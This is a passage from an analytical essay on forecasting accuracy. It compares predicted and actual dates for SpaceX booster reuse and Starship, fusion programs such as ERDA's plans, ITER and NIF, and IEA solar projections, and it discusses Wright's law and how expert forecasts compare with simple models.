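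SpaceX made the problem much easier by giving up on reusing the second stage. A Falcon 9 booster separates at about 2 kilometers a second, whereas the Shuttle orbiter returned from orbit at nearly 8. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so each kilogram of booster has only about a fifteenth as much energy to lose, and the booster doesn't need a shell of fragile heat-shield tiles.

SpaceX brought a booster down gently over the ocean in April 2014, then crashed two onto a floating platform in early 2015. It first landed one intact on 21 December 2015, at Cape Canaveral, and first launched a used booster on 30 March 2017. Three of Musk's forecasts about these steps are specific enough to score.

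| Made in | Forecast | Result | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | 80–90% likely that a booster from the next year's flights can land and fly again | Landing in December 2015, reflight in March 2017 | 1.2 for the landing, 2.4 for the reflight |
| April 2016 | A used booster flies again by about June | March 2017 | About 4 |
| May 2018 | One booster flies twice within 24 hours by the end of 2019 | Not by the end of 2025 | At least 4.6 |

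The first forecast was nearly right about the landing. Musk had expected at least a dozen launches in the following year, but SpaceX completed only five before the sixth rocket broke apart in June 2015, which grounded the rest. His probabilities may not have meant much, though, since he had also given the first attempt to land on the platform about even odds and admitted a few months later that he had more or less made that number up.

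In 2013 Richard Bowles, who ran the Singapore office of SpaceX's European competitor Arianespace, told a conference that SpaceX was selling a dream, in which he included both reusability and launches for $5 million or $15 million. He was proved wrong about reusability within four years, but his doubts about price have held up better. SpaceX's list price for a Falcon 9 launch rose from $62 million in 2016 to about $70 million in 2024. A SpaceX executive said in 2020 that a launch cost the company only $28 million, so SpaceX kept much of the saving.

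Most other competitors accepted that a booster could land but doubted that reusing it would pay. Tory Bruno, then head of United Launch Alliance (ULA), SpaceX's main American rival, said in 2020 that boosters would have to average about ten flights each to break even, and that nobody had come close. Musk replied that SpaceX roughly broke even after two flights of a booster and was ahead after three.

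They could differ so much because the answer depends heavily on how much payload the rocket loses by saving fuel for landing. Suppose the booster makes up 60% of the cost of a rocket, and refurbishing it costs a tenth as much as building a new one. If landing reduces the payload by 30%, reuse lowers the cost per kilogram once each booster averages about 2.5 flights. If landing reduces it by 40%, each booster has to average a little over four. The company also has to keep open a factory that builds far fewer boosters, which raises the number of flights needed toward Bruno's figure. But the smaller payload doesn't matter for a satellite that is still light enough for the rocket to carry.

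By the end of 2025 SpaceX had flown one booster more than 30 times and landed boosters more than 500 times. Even if Bruno was right about the break-even point, SpaceX's most-flown boosters had made three times as many flights as they needed to reach it.

Alain Charmeau, then head of Arianespace's parent company ArianeGroup, made a better argument against reuse in 2018. Europe had perhaps ten guaranteed launches a year, he said, so if each rocket could fly ten times, his factories would build one rocket and have no work until the next year. As with the Shuttle, reuse saves little unless many flights share the fixed costs.

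SpaceX got its flights by becoming its own biggest customer. It launched thousands of satellites for Starlink, its internet service, which had more than seven million customers by September 2025. The Space Review's *Back in the win column* (2025) counted more than 100 Falcon 9 launches in the first eight months of that year, a pace of at least 150 for the full year. The Shuttle took more than 19 years to reach 100. Charmeau was right about what reuse required and, for Europe in 2018, probably right about the result. If he made a mistake, it was to treat demand as fixed. Competitors have since changed their minds, at least about the engineering. Blue Origin landed the booster of its New Glenn rocket in November 2025, and European governments are paying for reusable prototypes.

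### Starship

With Starship, SpaceX is trying to reuse the whole rocket. The booster, Super Heavy, has 33 engines. The upper stage, also called Starship or just "the ship", is 52 meters tall and goes to orbit. Neither stage has landing legs for a return to base, and the launch tower catches each one between two mechanical arms. The ship returns at orbital speed behind a shield of tiles, which brings back the problem that SpaceX avoided with Falcon 9 by discarding the upper stage.

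Musk's dates for Starship have been even less reliable than his dates for driverless cars.

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | September 2017 | Two cargo ships go to Mars in 2022 | Not by December 2026 | At least 1.8 |
| Musk | September 2017 | People go to Mars in 2024 | Not by December 2026 | At least 1.3 |
| Musk | September 2019 | Starship reaches orbit within six months | 28 September 2026 | 14 |
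| Musk | September 2019 | People could fly on Starship in 2020 | Not by December 2026 | At least 5.7 |
| Musk | February 2022 | Starship reaches orbit in 2022 ("highly confident") | 28 September 2026 | About 5 |
| NASA | April 2024 | One ship refuels another in orbit in 2025 | Not by December 2026 | At least 1.5 |

The Mars forecasts have low ratios partly because they covered longer periods. Musk called the 2022 date aspirational when he gave it. Spacecraft can leave efficiently for Mars only about every 26 months, and the next opportunity after this winter's is around the end of 2028. A cargo flight then would have a ratio of about 2.2. In 2025 Musk gave even odds that an uncrewed Starship would leave for Mars at the end of 2026. It can't, because Starship would first need to refuel in orbit, which it has never done.

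The ratio of 14 for orbit is slightly misleading, because Starship came very close to orbital speed in March 2024, on its third full test flight. Counting that flight as a success would lower the ratio to 9. SpaceX then chose to keep flying paths that would bring the ship down in the Indian Ocean even if its engines didn't restart, since a ship that fails to restart in orbit stays up until the atmosphere drags it down, perhaps over a city. This sensible precaution added two and a half years to the official date.

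Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, came more than three years after Musk had hoped to reach orbit and ended after about four minutes. In October 2024, on Flight 5, the launch tower caught a booster on the first attempt. It caught two more in early 2025, on Flights 7 and 8, and SpaceX has flown two of the three again.

The ship did worse, failing on three flights in a row in 2025, according to The Space Review. Ships broke apart over the Caribbean in January and March, and another lost control in space in May. In June, another ship exploded on the ground before an engine test because a pressure tank burst below its rated pressure. These failures are closer to unknown unknowns than anything in the Shuttle's maintenance plan. SpaceX expected to lose test vehicles, but an industry observer said the company was now making mistakes not seen since much earlier in the program.

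Some journalists began to wonder whether Starship would ever work, and that summer *New York* magazine ran the headline "Is Elon Musk's Starship Doomed?" But Flight 10 met every major objective on 26 August, so a forecaster who had extrapolated from the previous three flights would soon have been proved wrong.

Starship's redesigned Version 3 first flew in 2026, and the flight was mostly successful (Dinner, 2026, *SpaceX targets July 16 for Starship Flight 13, reveals what went wrong*). On Flight 13, in July, the booster came down on target but hit the water hard (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *Super Heavy-Starship rocket chalks up mostly successful test flight*). Flight 14 took Starship to orbit for the first time on 28 September, exactly seven years after Musk said it would get there in less than six months. The flight also delivered the first 26 satellites of a new Starlink model.

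SpaceX planned to catch both stages of Flight 15, which it said would be the first full recovery of an orbital launch system, David reported before the launch in *Starship Flight 15* (2026). The rocket lifted off from Texas on 13 November. After an alarm in the booster's fuel system, SpaceX diverted the booster from the tower to the Gulf of Mexico. The booster exploded, according to the Associated Press's *SpaceX Starship Achieves Historic Midair Catch Despite Booster Explosion* (2026). The ship went on to orbit, released another 26 satellites and circled the Earth 14 times. The tower caught it on 14 November, 22.5 hours after launch, as Boyle describes in *Baby, She's Back! SpaceX Catches a Starship From Orbit for First Time* (2026).

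SpaceX had not flown Starship again by the start of December. Lausson (2026) reported on 1 December in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship devait marquer un tournant* that the company was preparing Flight 16 for later that month with a new booster and a new ship. It was meant to be the first Starship launch from Florida, but it may leave from Texas instead and repeat much of Flight 15. The US aviation regulator's documents no longer listed a planned date of 10 December.

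### What Starship still has to do

SpaceX has caught boosters and a ship, but it has never recovered both from the same flight. That looks like the easiest remaining step, since the tower has caught each separately. A problem with one fuel system prevented a double recovery in November, and the company can try again within weeks.

Flying a ship again is harder to forecast. No Starship has gone to space twice, and Flight 16 won't change that if it uses a new ship. The tower's catch proved that a ship can return from orbit intact, but NASA's orbiters did that 133 times and each still took months to prepare for the next flight. Reuse now depends on how many of the ship's heat-shield tiles need attention after a flight. SpaceX has designed for this more than NASA did. For Flight 15 it added parts to hold on the tiles most likely to fall off, and it fitted three of the satellites with cameras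 to inspect the shield before the ship returned. Nobody outside the company knows yet what condition the shield was in. If a ship needs three months of repairs between flights, Starship would be slow to reuse, like the Shuttle, though much bigger.

SpaceX also has to refuel one ship from another in orbit. On Flight 3 it moved very cold propellant between two tanks inside a single ship. To do this between ships, it must launch two, dock them and pump the propellant across while both are weightless. NASA is relying on this to land astronauts on the Moon, and some people estimate that each landing would need 15 to 20 tanker flights. With that many flights, the Moon program nearly requires rapid reuse. If each ship took four months between flights, as the Shuttle did, SpaceX would need at least 15 ships or would have to store propellant in orbit for a long time.

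The Moon landing has been delayed accordingly. When NASA chose Starship as its lander in April 2021, it aimed to land astronauts in 2024. In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, was still promising a landing in 2027. Boyle now gives 2028 as the earliest date, with a test of the landers in Earth orbit in 2027. If NASA lands astronauts at the start of 2028, the delay ratio will be 1.8.

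### Doubting the date and doubting the rocket

In September 2019, the claim that Starship wouldn't reach orbit within six months sounded similar to the claim that it never would. Starship still hadn't reached orbit the following March, so people who made either claim would have felt vindicated. The second claim was wrong, but it took seven years to find out.

A missed deadline is little evidence for one of these doubters over the other, because both expected it. Suppose the first gave Starship a 90% chance of reaching orbit by 2030 but only a 5% chance of doing so within six months, and the second gave it 30% and 2%. The first thought a miss was 95% likely and the second 98%. The miss favors both doubters by more than two to one over an enthusiast who gave a 60% chance of success within six months. When Starship reached orbit, that favored the first doubter over the second by about three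 to one, if they had spread their odds over the years in the same way.

Repeated delays are therefore good evidence that Musk's dates are too early, but weak evidence that his rockets won't work. They would be stronger evidence of that if they continued long past the dates that patient supporters expected. A doubter can keep the two claims separate by giving one number for the chance that a project ever succeeds and another for the date if it does. The same distinction applies to AGI. Erdil, whose median for full automation is 2040, doubts the date. If AGI fails to arrive in 2028, that will support Erdil against Kokotajlo but give little support to someone who thinks AGI is impossible.

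Whether a project finishes on time is weak evidence of whether it will be worth having, so skeptics who doubt AGI on economic grounds need to consider forecasts of cost as well as of schedule and technical success. NASA was only about 30% late with the Shuttle and easily showed that an orbiter could fly again, but the cost per flight was 12 times its forecast. SpaceX was later with Falcon 9, relative to some of its forecasts, but the rocket became the cheapest large one to operate.

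Some reusable rockets were never completed, so Falcon 9 and Starship alone don't show that ambitious rockets arrive late but do arrive. In 1986 the US government announced the National Aero-Space Plane, which was to take off from a runway and fly to orbit, and gave up on it in 1993. Lockheed Martin won a NASA contract in 1996 to build the X-33, a half-size test model for a Shuttle replacement that would reach orbit in a single stage. The X-33 was due to fly in 1999, but its hydrogen tank failed in a ground test that November. NASA canceled the project in 2001, after the agency and Lockheed Martin had spent more than $1 billion. Two private companies, Rotary Rocket and Kistler Aerospace, ran out of money before their reusable rockets reached space.

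An average delay ratio leaves out the four failed programs because none was finished. Counting New Glenn and the three programs above, four reusable rockets flew to space and four never did, so someone who had doubted all eight would have been right about half. The failed designs may still have been possible, since the X-33's builders might have fixed the tank with more time and money. But a forecast has to allow for the money running out, even for a program with strong backing. In 1996 the X-33 had a major contractor, a government customer and a target date three years away.

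## Fusion power

A fusion power plant would make electricity from the heat that light atomic nuclei release when they join together. Most designs heat deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to more than 100 million degrees. The tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber with magnets that keep the fuel off the walls, is the leading machine for holding fuel that hot. Inertial fusion instead crushes a tiny capsule of fuel, usually with lasers, so that it burns before it can fly apart.

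A fusion plant's fuel must first release more energy than it takes to heat it, which physicists call a Q above 1. The whole plant must then generate more electricity than it uses, and finally sell that electricity at a competitive price. Only the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser in California, has reached a Q above 1. In December 2022 the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, but the laser drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. As of September 2026, no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility consumed, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026).

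### Always thirty years away

Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be* traces the joke to a physicist whom *BusinessWeek* quoted in 1990. Forecasts are much older. The trade magazine *Modern Power Systems* mentions one from 1955, and *Science News*' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy* reprints one from 1968. Dean's *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (2004) gives the 1990 target, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported the 1995 panel's view.

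| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Longest wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homi Bhabha, India's Atomic Energy Commission | 1955 | Fusion generates electricity in about 20 years | 20 years | Missed |
| David Rose, physicist | 1968 | Full-scale development could begin within 5 years, and grid power might follow 20 to 30 years later | 35 years | Missed |
| US energy research agency | 1976 | A demonstration plant runs in 1998, with "aggressive" funding | 22 years | Missed, without the funding |
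| US advisory committee | 1990 | A demonstration plant runs in 2025, with larger budgets | 35 years | Missed, without the funding |
| US review panel | 1995 | A demonstration plant by about 2025 is reasonable, if the money is available | 30 years | Missed, without the funding |

A few years after his forecast, a reporter asked Bhabha how much longer fusion would take. He answered "Twenty minus two," which was consistent with his forecast. His delay ratio is now at least 3.6, and Rose's is at least 1.7, even using the latest date Rose gave.

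The waits in the table run from 20 to 35 years over four decades, so the joke describes them fairly well. Turchi (2022), drawing on 60 years in the field, writes in *Fusion power's future* that the promised wait always equaled the age of the research program, growing from 10 years to 20 and then to 30. Some of the forecasts fit this rule closely. Counting from 1953, the first year of US spending listed in PPPL's *OFES and DP Budgets for Fusion, 1953-2002*, the program was 23 years old in 1976, when the forecast wait was 22 years, and 37 years old in 1990, when it was 35. By Turchi's rule the reactor would now be more than 70 years away, much longer than most people in the field expect.

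Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke on 45 texts from 1986 to 2022. They concluded that scientists expected a first plant to be 19 years away in the early 1990s, 28 years away in the early 2000s and early 2010s, and 18 years away by the time of the study. But about a dozen of the texts only repeat the joke. One of these is a book whose author wanted to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away, and Takeda and colleagues counted it as a forecast of 50 years.

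They also fitted a straight line, in which the predicted wait for a first plant shrank by 2.5 years per decade. That trend isn't statistically significant. Even if it were real, it would be much slower than the ten years per decade needed for a forecast to come true. At 2.5 years per decade, a plant predicted to be 18 years away would take about 70 years to arrive.

### The 1976 plan and the money

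Three of the forecasts in the table depended on funding. The most explicit about this came in 1976 from ERDA, the agency that then ran US fusion research. Its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* gave a separate date for each level of spending.

| Funding level | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978 until the plant runs, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | Perhaps never | |
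| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

A slower program would save almost nothing, because the government would have to pay for laboratories and staff for more years. In 1980 Congress passed an act calling for a similar program costing $20 billion over 20 years. But the energy crisis was ending, and Dean says the government never carried out the act. The next table compares ERDA's aggressive plan with actual budgets from Dean and, for 1984, from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The conversion to 1978 dollars is approximate.

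| Fiscal year | Aggressive plan | Actual budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $650 million | About $310 million |
| 1990 | $746 million | About $180 million |
| 1995 | $1,041 million | About $180 million |
| 1997 | $703 million | About $110 million |

By 1997 the US was spending less on magnetic fusion than the $159 million ERDA listed for 1976. In effect it had chosen level I, the funding level at which ERDA had warned that a practical fusion system might never be built. In the Idea Machines episode *Fusion, Planning, Programs, and Politics with Stephen Dean*, the host considers ERDA's warning an accurate prediction.

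ERDA forecast a fusion plant by 1998 if Congress funded the program. Congress didn't, so the outcome can't show that the forecast was wrong, and a delay ratio for it would be meaningless. Anyone who repeated the date without the condition did make a wrong forecast. They needed to multiply the chance that a funded program would finish on time by the chance of funding. If those chances were 60% and 20%, the chance of a plant by 1998 was about 12%.

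The machines that were funded allow a partial test of ERDA's judgment. ERDA expected the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton to start in mid-1981, and it started in December 1982, a delay ratio of 1.3. The reactor's performance fell further short than its schedule. Its builders had hoped to get as much fusion energy out as they put in (a Q of 1), but its best Q was about 0.3. The larger Joint European Torus (JET) in England reached 0.67 in 1997.

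A demonstration plant in 1998 looks unlikely even with full funding. ERDA's schedule required four generations of tokamak, each performing well enough to justify the next, and the government would have had to choose the second in 1979, before the first had run. Lack of money was probably the main reason the US had no plant in 1998, but it may not have been the only one.

The funding condition also became a weaker excuse each time forecasters used it. The 1990 committee assumed that the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year. By 1995 the review panel could see the money was unlikely to come and spent most of its effort on a cheaper program.

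### ITER

ITER, a tokamak that 35 nations are building in southern France, should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating (a Q of 10). It won't generate electricity. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) notes that ITER may need another 300 megawatts of electricity to run. A power station turns perhaps 40% of its heat into electricity, so even with a turbine ITER would use more electricity than it generated.

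| Announced in | Planned start | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | First plasma in 2016 | 10 |
| 2008 | First plasma in 2018 | 10 |
| 2010 | First plasma in late 2019 | 9 |
| 2016 | First plasma in late 2025 | 9 |
| 2024 | Fusion research with deuterium in 2035 | 11 |

When ITER's members signed the agreement to build the reactor, they hoped to start it in 2016, though World Nuclear News treats 2018 as the original date. In the 18 years from 2006 to 2024, the official start date slipped by 19 years.

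The last row overstates the recent delay. First plasma was to be a brief, low-power test, and in 2024 the project replaced it with research on a more complete machine. The start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel ITER needs to reach its goal, is a fairer measure. That date was 2027 in the 2010 plan, 2035 in the 2016 plan and 2039 in the 2024 plan. It slipped eight years in the six years between the first two plans, but only four in the eight years after that, so ITER has finally been getting closer to it.

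Several causes of the delays were hard to foresee in detail. Sections of the steel vessel arrived with edges that didn't match well enough to weld, cooling pipes cracked from corrosion, and the pandemic closed factories. A forecaster could still have expected trouble because the project's members each make different parts of the machine. Europe, for example, makes five of the vessel's nine sections, and South Korea makes four.

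Assembly has gone better under the new plan. Workers installed the sixth of nine modules in July 2026, almost six months early. They lowered the seventh into place on 25–26 November with less than five centimeters to spare on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The last two should follow by mid-2027, and then the team has to join all nine. If ITER starts in 2035, the delay ratio for the 2006 forecast will be 2.9.

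### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is a useful comparison because it received its funding. The US Department of Energy pays for it through its nuclear weapons program, mainly so that scientists can study the weapons without testing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Toward Commercial Fusion Energy* defines ignition as the point when a fusion reaction releases more energy than went directly into creating it. In 2004 Dean reported that NIF was aiming for ignition around 2010. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, judged in 2005 that ignition that early was possible but unlikely. When NIF opened in 2009, its managers planned to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. NIF reached it on 5 December 2022, a delay ratio of about 4.

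NIF's lasers heat the inside of a small metal can, which fills with X-rays. The X-rays blow off the outer layer of a fuel capsule in the middle, which drives the rest of the capsule inwards and squeezes the fuel. This worked in simulations, but in the first experiments the pressure at the center reached less than half of what was needed for ignition.

The simulations were wrong in several ways. More laser light bounced back out of the can than physicists expected, and crossing beams passed energy to one another, so the X-rays squeezed the capsule unevenly. The plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, though far thinner than a hair, left a dent that grew as the capsule collapsed. Small flaws in the capsule grew in the same way, and some of its material mixed into the fuel and cooled it. Physicists had known for decades that beams scatter and flaws grow, but they underestimated both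 effects. The membrane was closer to an unknown unknown, since hardly anyone had thought it would matter.

The team changed the timing of the laser pulse, replaced the plastic capsules with smoother diamond ones and used less gas in the can. Progress looked slow for most of a decade. Then the energy released per shot rose from under 0.2 megajoules in early 2021 to 3.15 in December 2022 and 8.6 in April 2025. Fusion heats the fuel, which causes more fusion, so small improvements have large effects once a shot is close to ignition. A forecaster who extrapolated from the 2012–2020 trend would have badly underestimated progress over the next five years.

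The inventor Danny Hillis, an outsider, made a more accurate forecast than the managers. In 2010 he bet on a fusion breakthrough by the end of 2020. Long Now, a foundation he helped start, counts the 2022 shot as two years late, which gives a delay ratio of 1.2 (12 years instead of 10).

NIF's record also gives some reason to doubt Dean's claim that the US would probably have reached ignition with magnets by 2004 if it had built a tokamak for that purpose in the 1990s. NIF had steady funding and still took ten years longer than its managers planned. Another reason for doubt is that Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan. He could still be right, since magnetic fusion and laser fusion have different problems.

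### Private companies

Private investors are now supplying some of the money that Congress withheld. Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in any previous full year. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, has raised $4 billion. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this is about 30% of all the capital the industry has raised. That would put the industry's total at around $13 billion, perhaps a fifth of what ERDA's aggressive plan would cost in today's money.

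| Company | Made in | Forecast | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 2014 | A prototype in five years | Abandoned |
| Commonwealth | 2021 | Its SPARC tokamak gets Q above 1 by 2025 | Moved to 2027 |
| Commonwealth | 2021 | Its ARC plant supplies the grid in the early 2030s | Unchanged |
| General Fusion | 2021 | A demonstration plant runs in England in 2025 | Missed |
| Helion | 2021 | A test machine shows net electricity in 2024 | Missed |
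| Helion | 2023 | A plant supplies Microsoft in 2028 | Date not yet reached |

Every forecast in the table whose date has passed was wrong. Commonwealth has the strongest case for its new dates. Writing for the company in August, Shankland (2026) said in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that Commonwealth would start operating SPARC in the coming months, with simple low-power runs before any attempt at net energy. The engineers designed SPARC for a Q above 10, so it could fall well short of that and still produce net energy, which requires a Q above 1. They also dealt first with the riskiest part, the powerful superconducting magnets, which outside experts had doubted the company could build. The company successfully tested a large prototype in 2021 and has since tested 13 of the production magnets.

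SPARC has slipped by about two years, but ARC is still due in the early 2030s. Either the original schedule had slack in it, or the company is now allowing too little time to learn from SPARC before finishing ARC. ARC should also generate about 400 megawatts of electricity, while SPARC will not generate any. Other companies have further to go. Pacific Fusion, for example, only broke ground on a test site in New Mexico in late August 2026.

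### The triple product

Physicists measure progress with the triple product, which multiplies the fuel's density, temperature and confinement time. Confinement time is how long the fuel would take to lose its heat if nothing replaced it. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains the Lawson criterion, the idea behind the triple product, and compiles results from many experiments.

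The reason for multiplying these three numbers is simple. At roughly 100 to 200 million degrees, fusion power rises with the square of density times temperature:

fusion power ∝ (density × temperature)²

The fuel loses heat at a rate that depends on how much it holds and how well the machine insulates it:

heat loss ∝ density × temperature ÷ confinement time

The ratio of fusion power to heat loss is proportional to density × temperature × confinement time. When this product is high enough, fusion keeps the fuel hot without external heating.

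From the late 1960s to the mid-1990s, the best triple product in a tokamak doubled about every two years, roughly as fast as Moore's law. Japan's JT-60 tokamak then reached about half the value a self-heating plasma needs. No magnetic machine has clearly exceeded that value since, although NIF's laser shots have.

Fusion power rose even faster. Dean (2002) describes a 100-million-fold increase in 20 years, or a doubling every nine months, to more than 10 megawatts by the mid-1990s. The 1995 panel cited the same increase and thought ignition needed "only a rather modest further extension of this progress". At that rate, fusion power would have reached 1,000 megawatts, as much heat as a fair-sized power station produces, by about 2000. But the record for a magnetic machine is still the 16 megawatts that JET reached in 1997.

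Part of the rise was a one-time gain from changing the fuel. Most early experiments used deuterium alone, and adding tritium multiplies the power by a hundred or more. The rest came mainly from bigger machines, because a larger plasma takes longer to lose its heat. Governments began the three largest tokamaks during the energy crisis of the mid-1970s. The next big step was ITER, with about ten times JET's plasma volume, and no single country would pay for it. The trend slowed when governments stopped paying for bigger machines.

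This weakens Kokotajlo's argument that forecasters shouldn't predict a slowdown in a steady trend just to be safe. In 1995 the fusion trend had held for more than 20 years and the physics allowed it to continue, but a forecaster also had to ask what each further doubling would cost and who would pay.

The triple product also leaves out most of what a power plant needs. Wurzel and Hsu call the Lawson criterion one of many equally important factors. ERDA listed 21 requirements for a demonstration plant, and only four were physics. The other 17 included materials that survive years of radiation, a supply of tritium, maintenance and cost. Even if the triple product had kept doubling, engineers would still have had to meet those requirements.

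SPARC may restart the trend without a machine as large as ITER. Stronger magnets can hold denser fuel in a smaller space, so each step costs less. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) now also plots Q against the date each experiment achieved it. If SPARC works as designed, it will be the first magnetic machine on that plot with a Q above 1.

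## Solar power and Covid-19 vaccines

Most forecasts for fusion were too early. For solar panels and Covid-19 vaccines, most experts made the opposite mistake.

### Forecasts of solar installations

The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year, and other modelers use its scenarios to calibrate their own. The 2010 edition projected that the world would have 180 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels in 2024. The world reached that total in January 2015, according to pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*, which gives a delay ratio of about 0.3. By the end of 2024 the total was about 2,300 GW, more than 12 times the projection. Doubling the time in a forecast to allow for surprises may suit a list of steps, but here it would have moved the expected date for 180 GW from 2024 to 2038.

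Later projections were also too low. pv magazine's *EuPD Research* (2011), ScienceAlert, and pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported three of them at the time. The two newest are in TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* and Touriño Jacobo's *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (2026).

| Published | IEA projection | What happened |
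|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 180 GW of panels in total by 2024 | Reached in January 2015 |
| 2011 | 740 terawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2035 | Passed in 2020, and about 2,800 in 2025 |
| Early 2016 | About 50 GW of new panels a year | 97 GW in 2017 |
| 2018 | New panels decline to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2025 | About 540 GW of new panels a year to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| November 2026 | 3,600 GW of new panels from 2026 to 2031 | Period not over |

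The IEA counted 605 GW of new solar PV capacity worldwide in 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026). Other counts for that year are 664 GW and 698 GW.

The IEA can defend itself in the same way as ERDA, whose 1976 fusion dates depended on funding that never came. The IEA's main scenarios assume that governments will do only what they have announced, and governments then did much more. China's solar target for 2020, for example, rose from 1.8 GW in 2008 to 105 GW in 2016. But this excuse is weaker than ERDA's, because governments raised their targets partly in response to falling prices, which a forecaster could have allowed for. The IEA's direct market forecasts were also too low. After a record 153 GW of new renewable capacity of all kinds in 2015, it expected additions to fall to 148 GW, 134 GW and 131 GW in the next three years, according to Carbon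 Brief, but the market kept growing.

Other forecasters did little better. Greenpeace, which was unlikely to be biased against solar, also expected too little growth. In 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected installations to level off at 120–125 GW a year through 2024, but the world installed about 135 GW in 2020, as PV Tech noted. The IEA isn't bad at forecasting in general. Researchers at LUT University in Finland reviewed every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine that its projections of total energy demand were largely accurate.

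After the 2018 edition, the IEA explained its thinking in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* Annual installations had been growing by 27% a year. At that pace they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. The IEA pointed out that the 2030 figure was more than six times the capacity of all the power plants built in 2015. It also argued that low prices don't guarantee growth, since onshore wind was 30% cheaper than solar but its installations had fallen two years in a row.

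The IEA was right about 2020, when installations fell well short of 200 GW. But 27% annual growth from 97 GW in 2017 gives about 660 GW in 2025, in the middle of the three counts for that year. The match is partly luck, because growth was slow at first and then reached 93% in 2023. Still, a simple extrapolation that the IEA considered implausible was about right eight years later, and the IEA's baseline was too low by a factor of six or more.

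That trend may now be ending. According to pv magazine's *Solar approaches 3 TW, but the industry faces new challenges* (2026), growth slowed to 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* reports that the industry group SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall by 8% in 2026. The old trend would require them to rise to about 830 GW. The IEA's newest forecast is again flat, averaging 600 GW a year. This time the industry partly agrees, although SolarPower Europe's projected total for 2030 still implies more than 700 GW a year.

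### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, proposed that the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

cost = starting cost × (1 − learning rate)^(number of doublings)

*Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the learning rate for solar modules has been about 23%. At that rate, if a module costs $1.00 per watt when the world has made 100 GW of them, it would cost 77 cents at 200 GW, 59 cents at 400 GW and 46 cents at 800 GW. The first 23% drop takes 100 GW of new production and the third takes 400 GW, so the price falls at a steady yearly rate only if production keeps growing exponentially.

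An error in forecasting growth therefore leads to an error in forecasting cost. Creutzig found that the IEA had expected solar capacity to grow by 16–32% a year between 1998 and 2010, but it grew by 38% on average. At 19% a year, capacity multiplies by 5.7 in a decade, or 2.5 doublings, and a $1.00 module falls to 52 cents. At 38%, capacity multiplies by 25, and the module falls to 30 cents. A forecaster who assumes slow growth will predict expensive panels, which will then seem to justify the assumption. Many energy models handled this learning poorly. They also left out people who would pay extra for rooftop panels, and reduced a variety of subsidies to something like a single carbon price.

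*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested Wright's law against five other formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, followed closely by the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. The two are hard to tell apart because production of most of these technologies grew exponentially, and both laws make the same predictions when it does.

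### Experts compared with simple models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked whether experts or simple models had better predicted the costs of nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen. The experts' forecasts came from structured surveys. The models extended past data using Wright's law or Moore's law. Meng and colleagues gave each model only the data available at some earlier date, at most ten years back, and compared its forecast with the actual cost in 2019.

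The actual cost fell inside the models' 90% ranges (5th to 95th percentile) much more often than inside the experts', largely because the experts' ranges were too narrow. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But for five of the six, the median forecasts of both experts and models were too high.

CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* cautions that six related technologies over one decade are not enough to show that models usually beat experts, and that experts are often the only source available for a new technology with no cost data.

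Some forecasts greatly underestimated how fast prices would fall. Way and colleagues (2022) found that big energy models projected solar power to get 2.6% cheaper a year on average during the 2010s, and that none projected more than 6%. It got about 15% cheaper a year, which is a fall of about 80% over ten years, compared with 23% at the average projected rate. A curve fitted to 1,100 expert forecasts of battery prices for electric trucks reached $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050. According to *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition*, prices were already down to that level in 2024.

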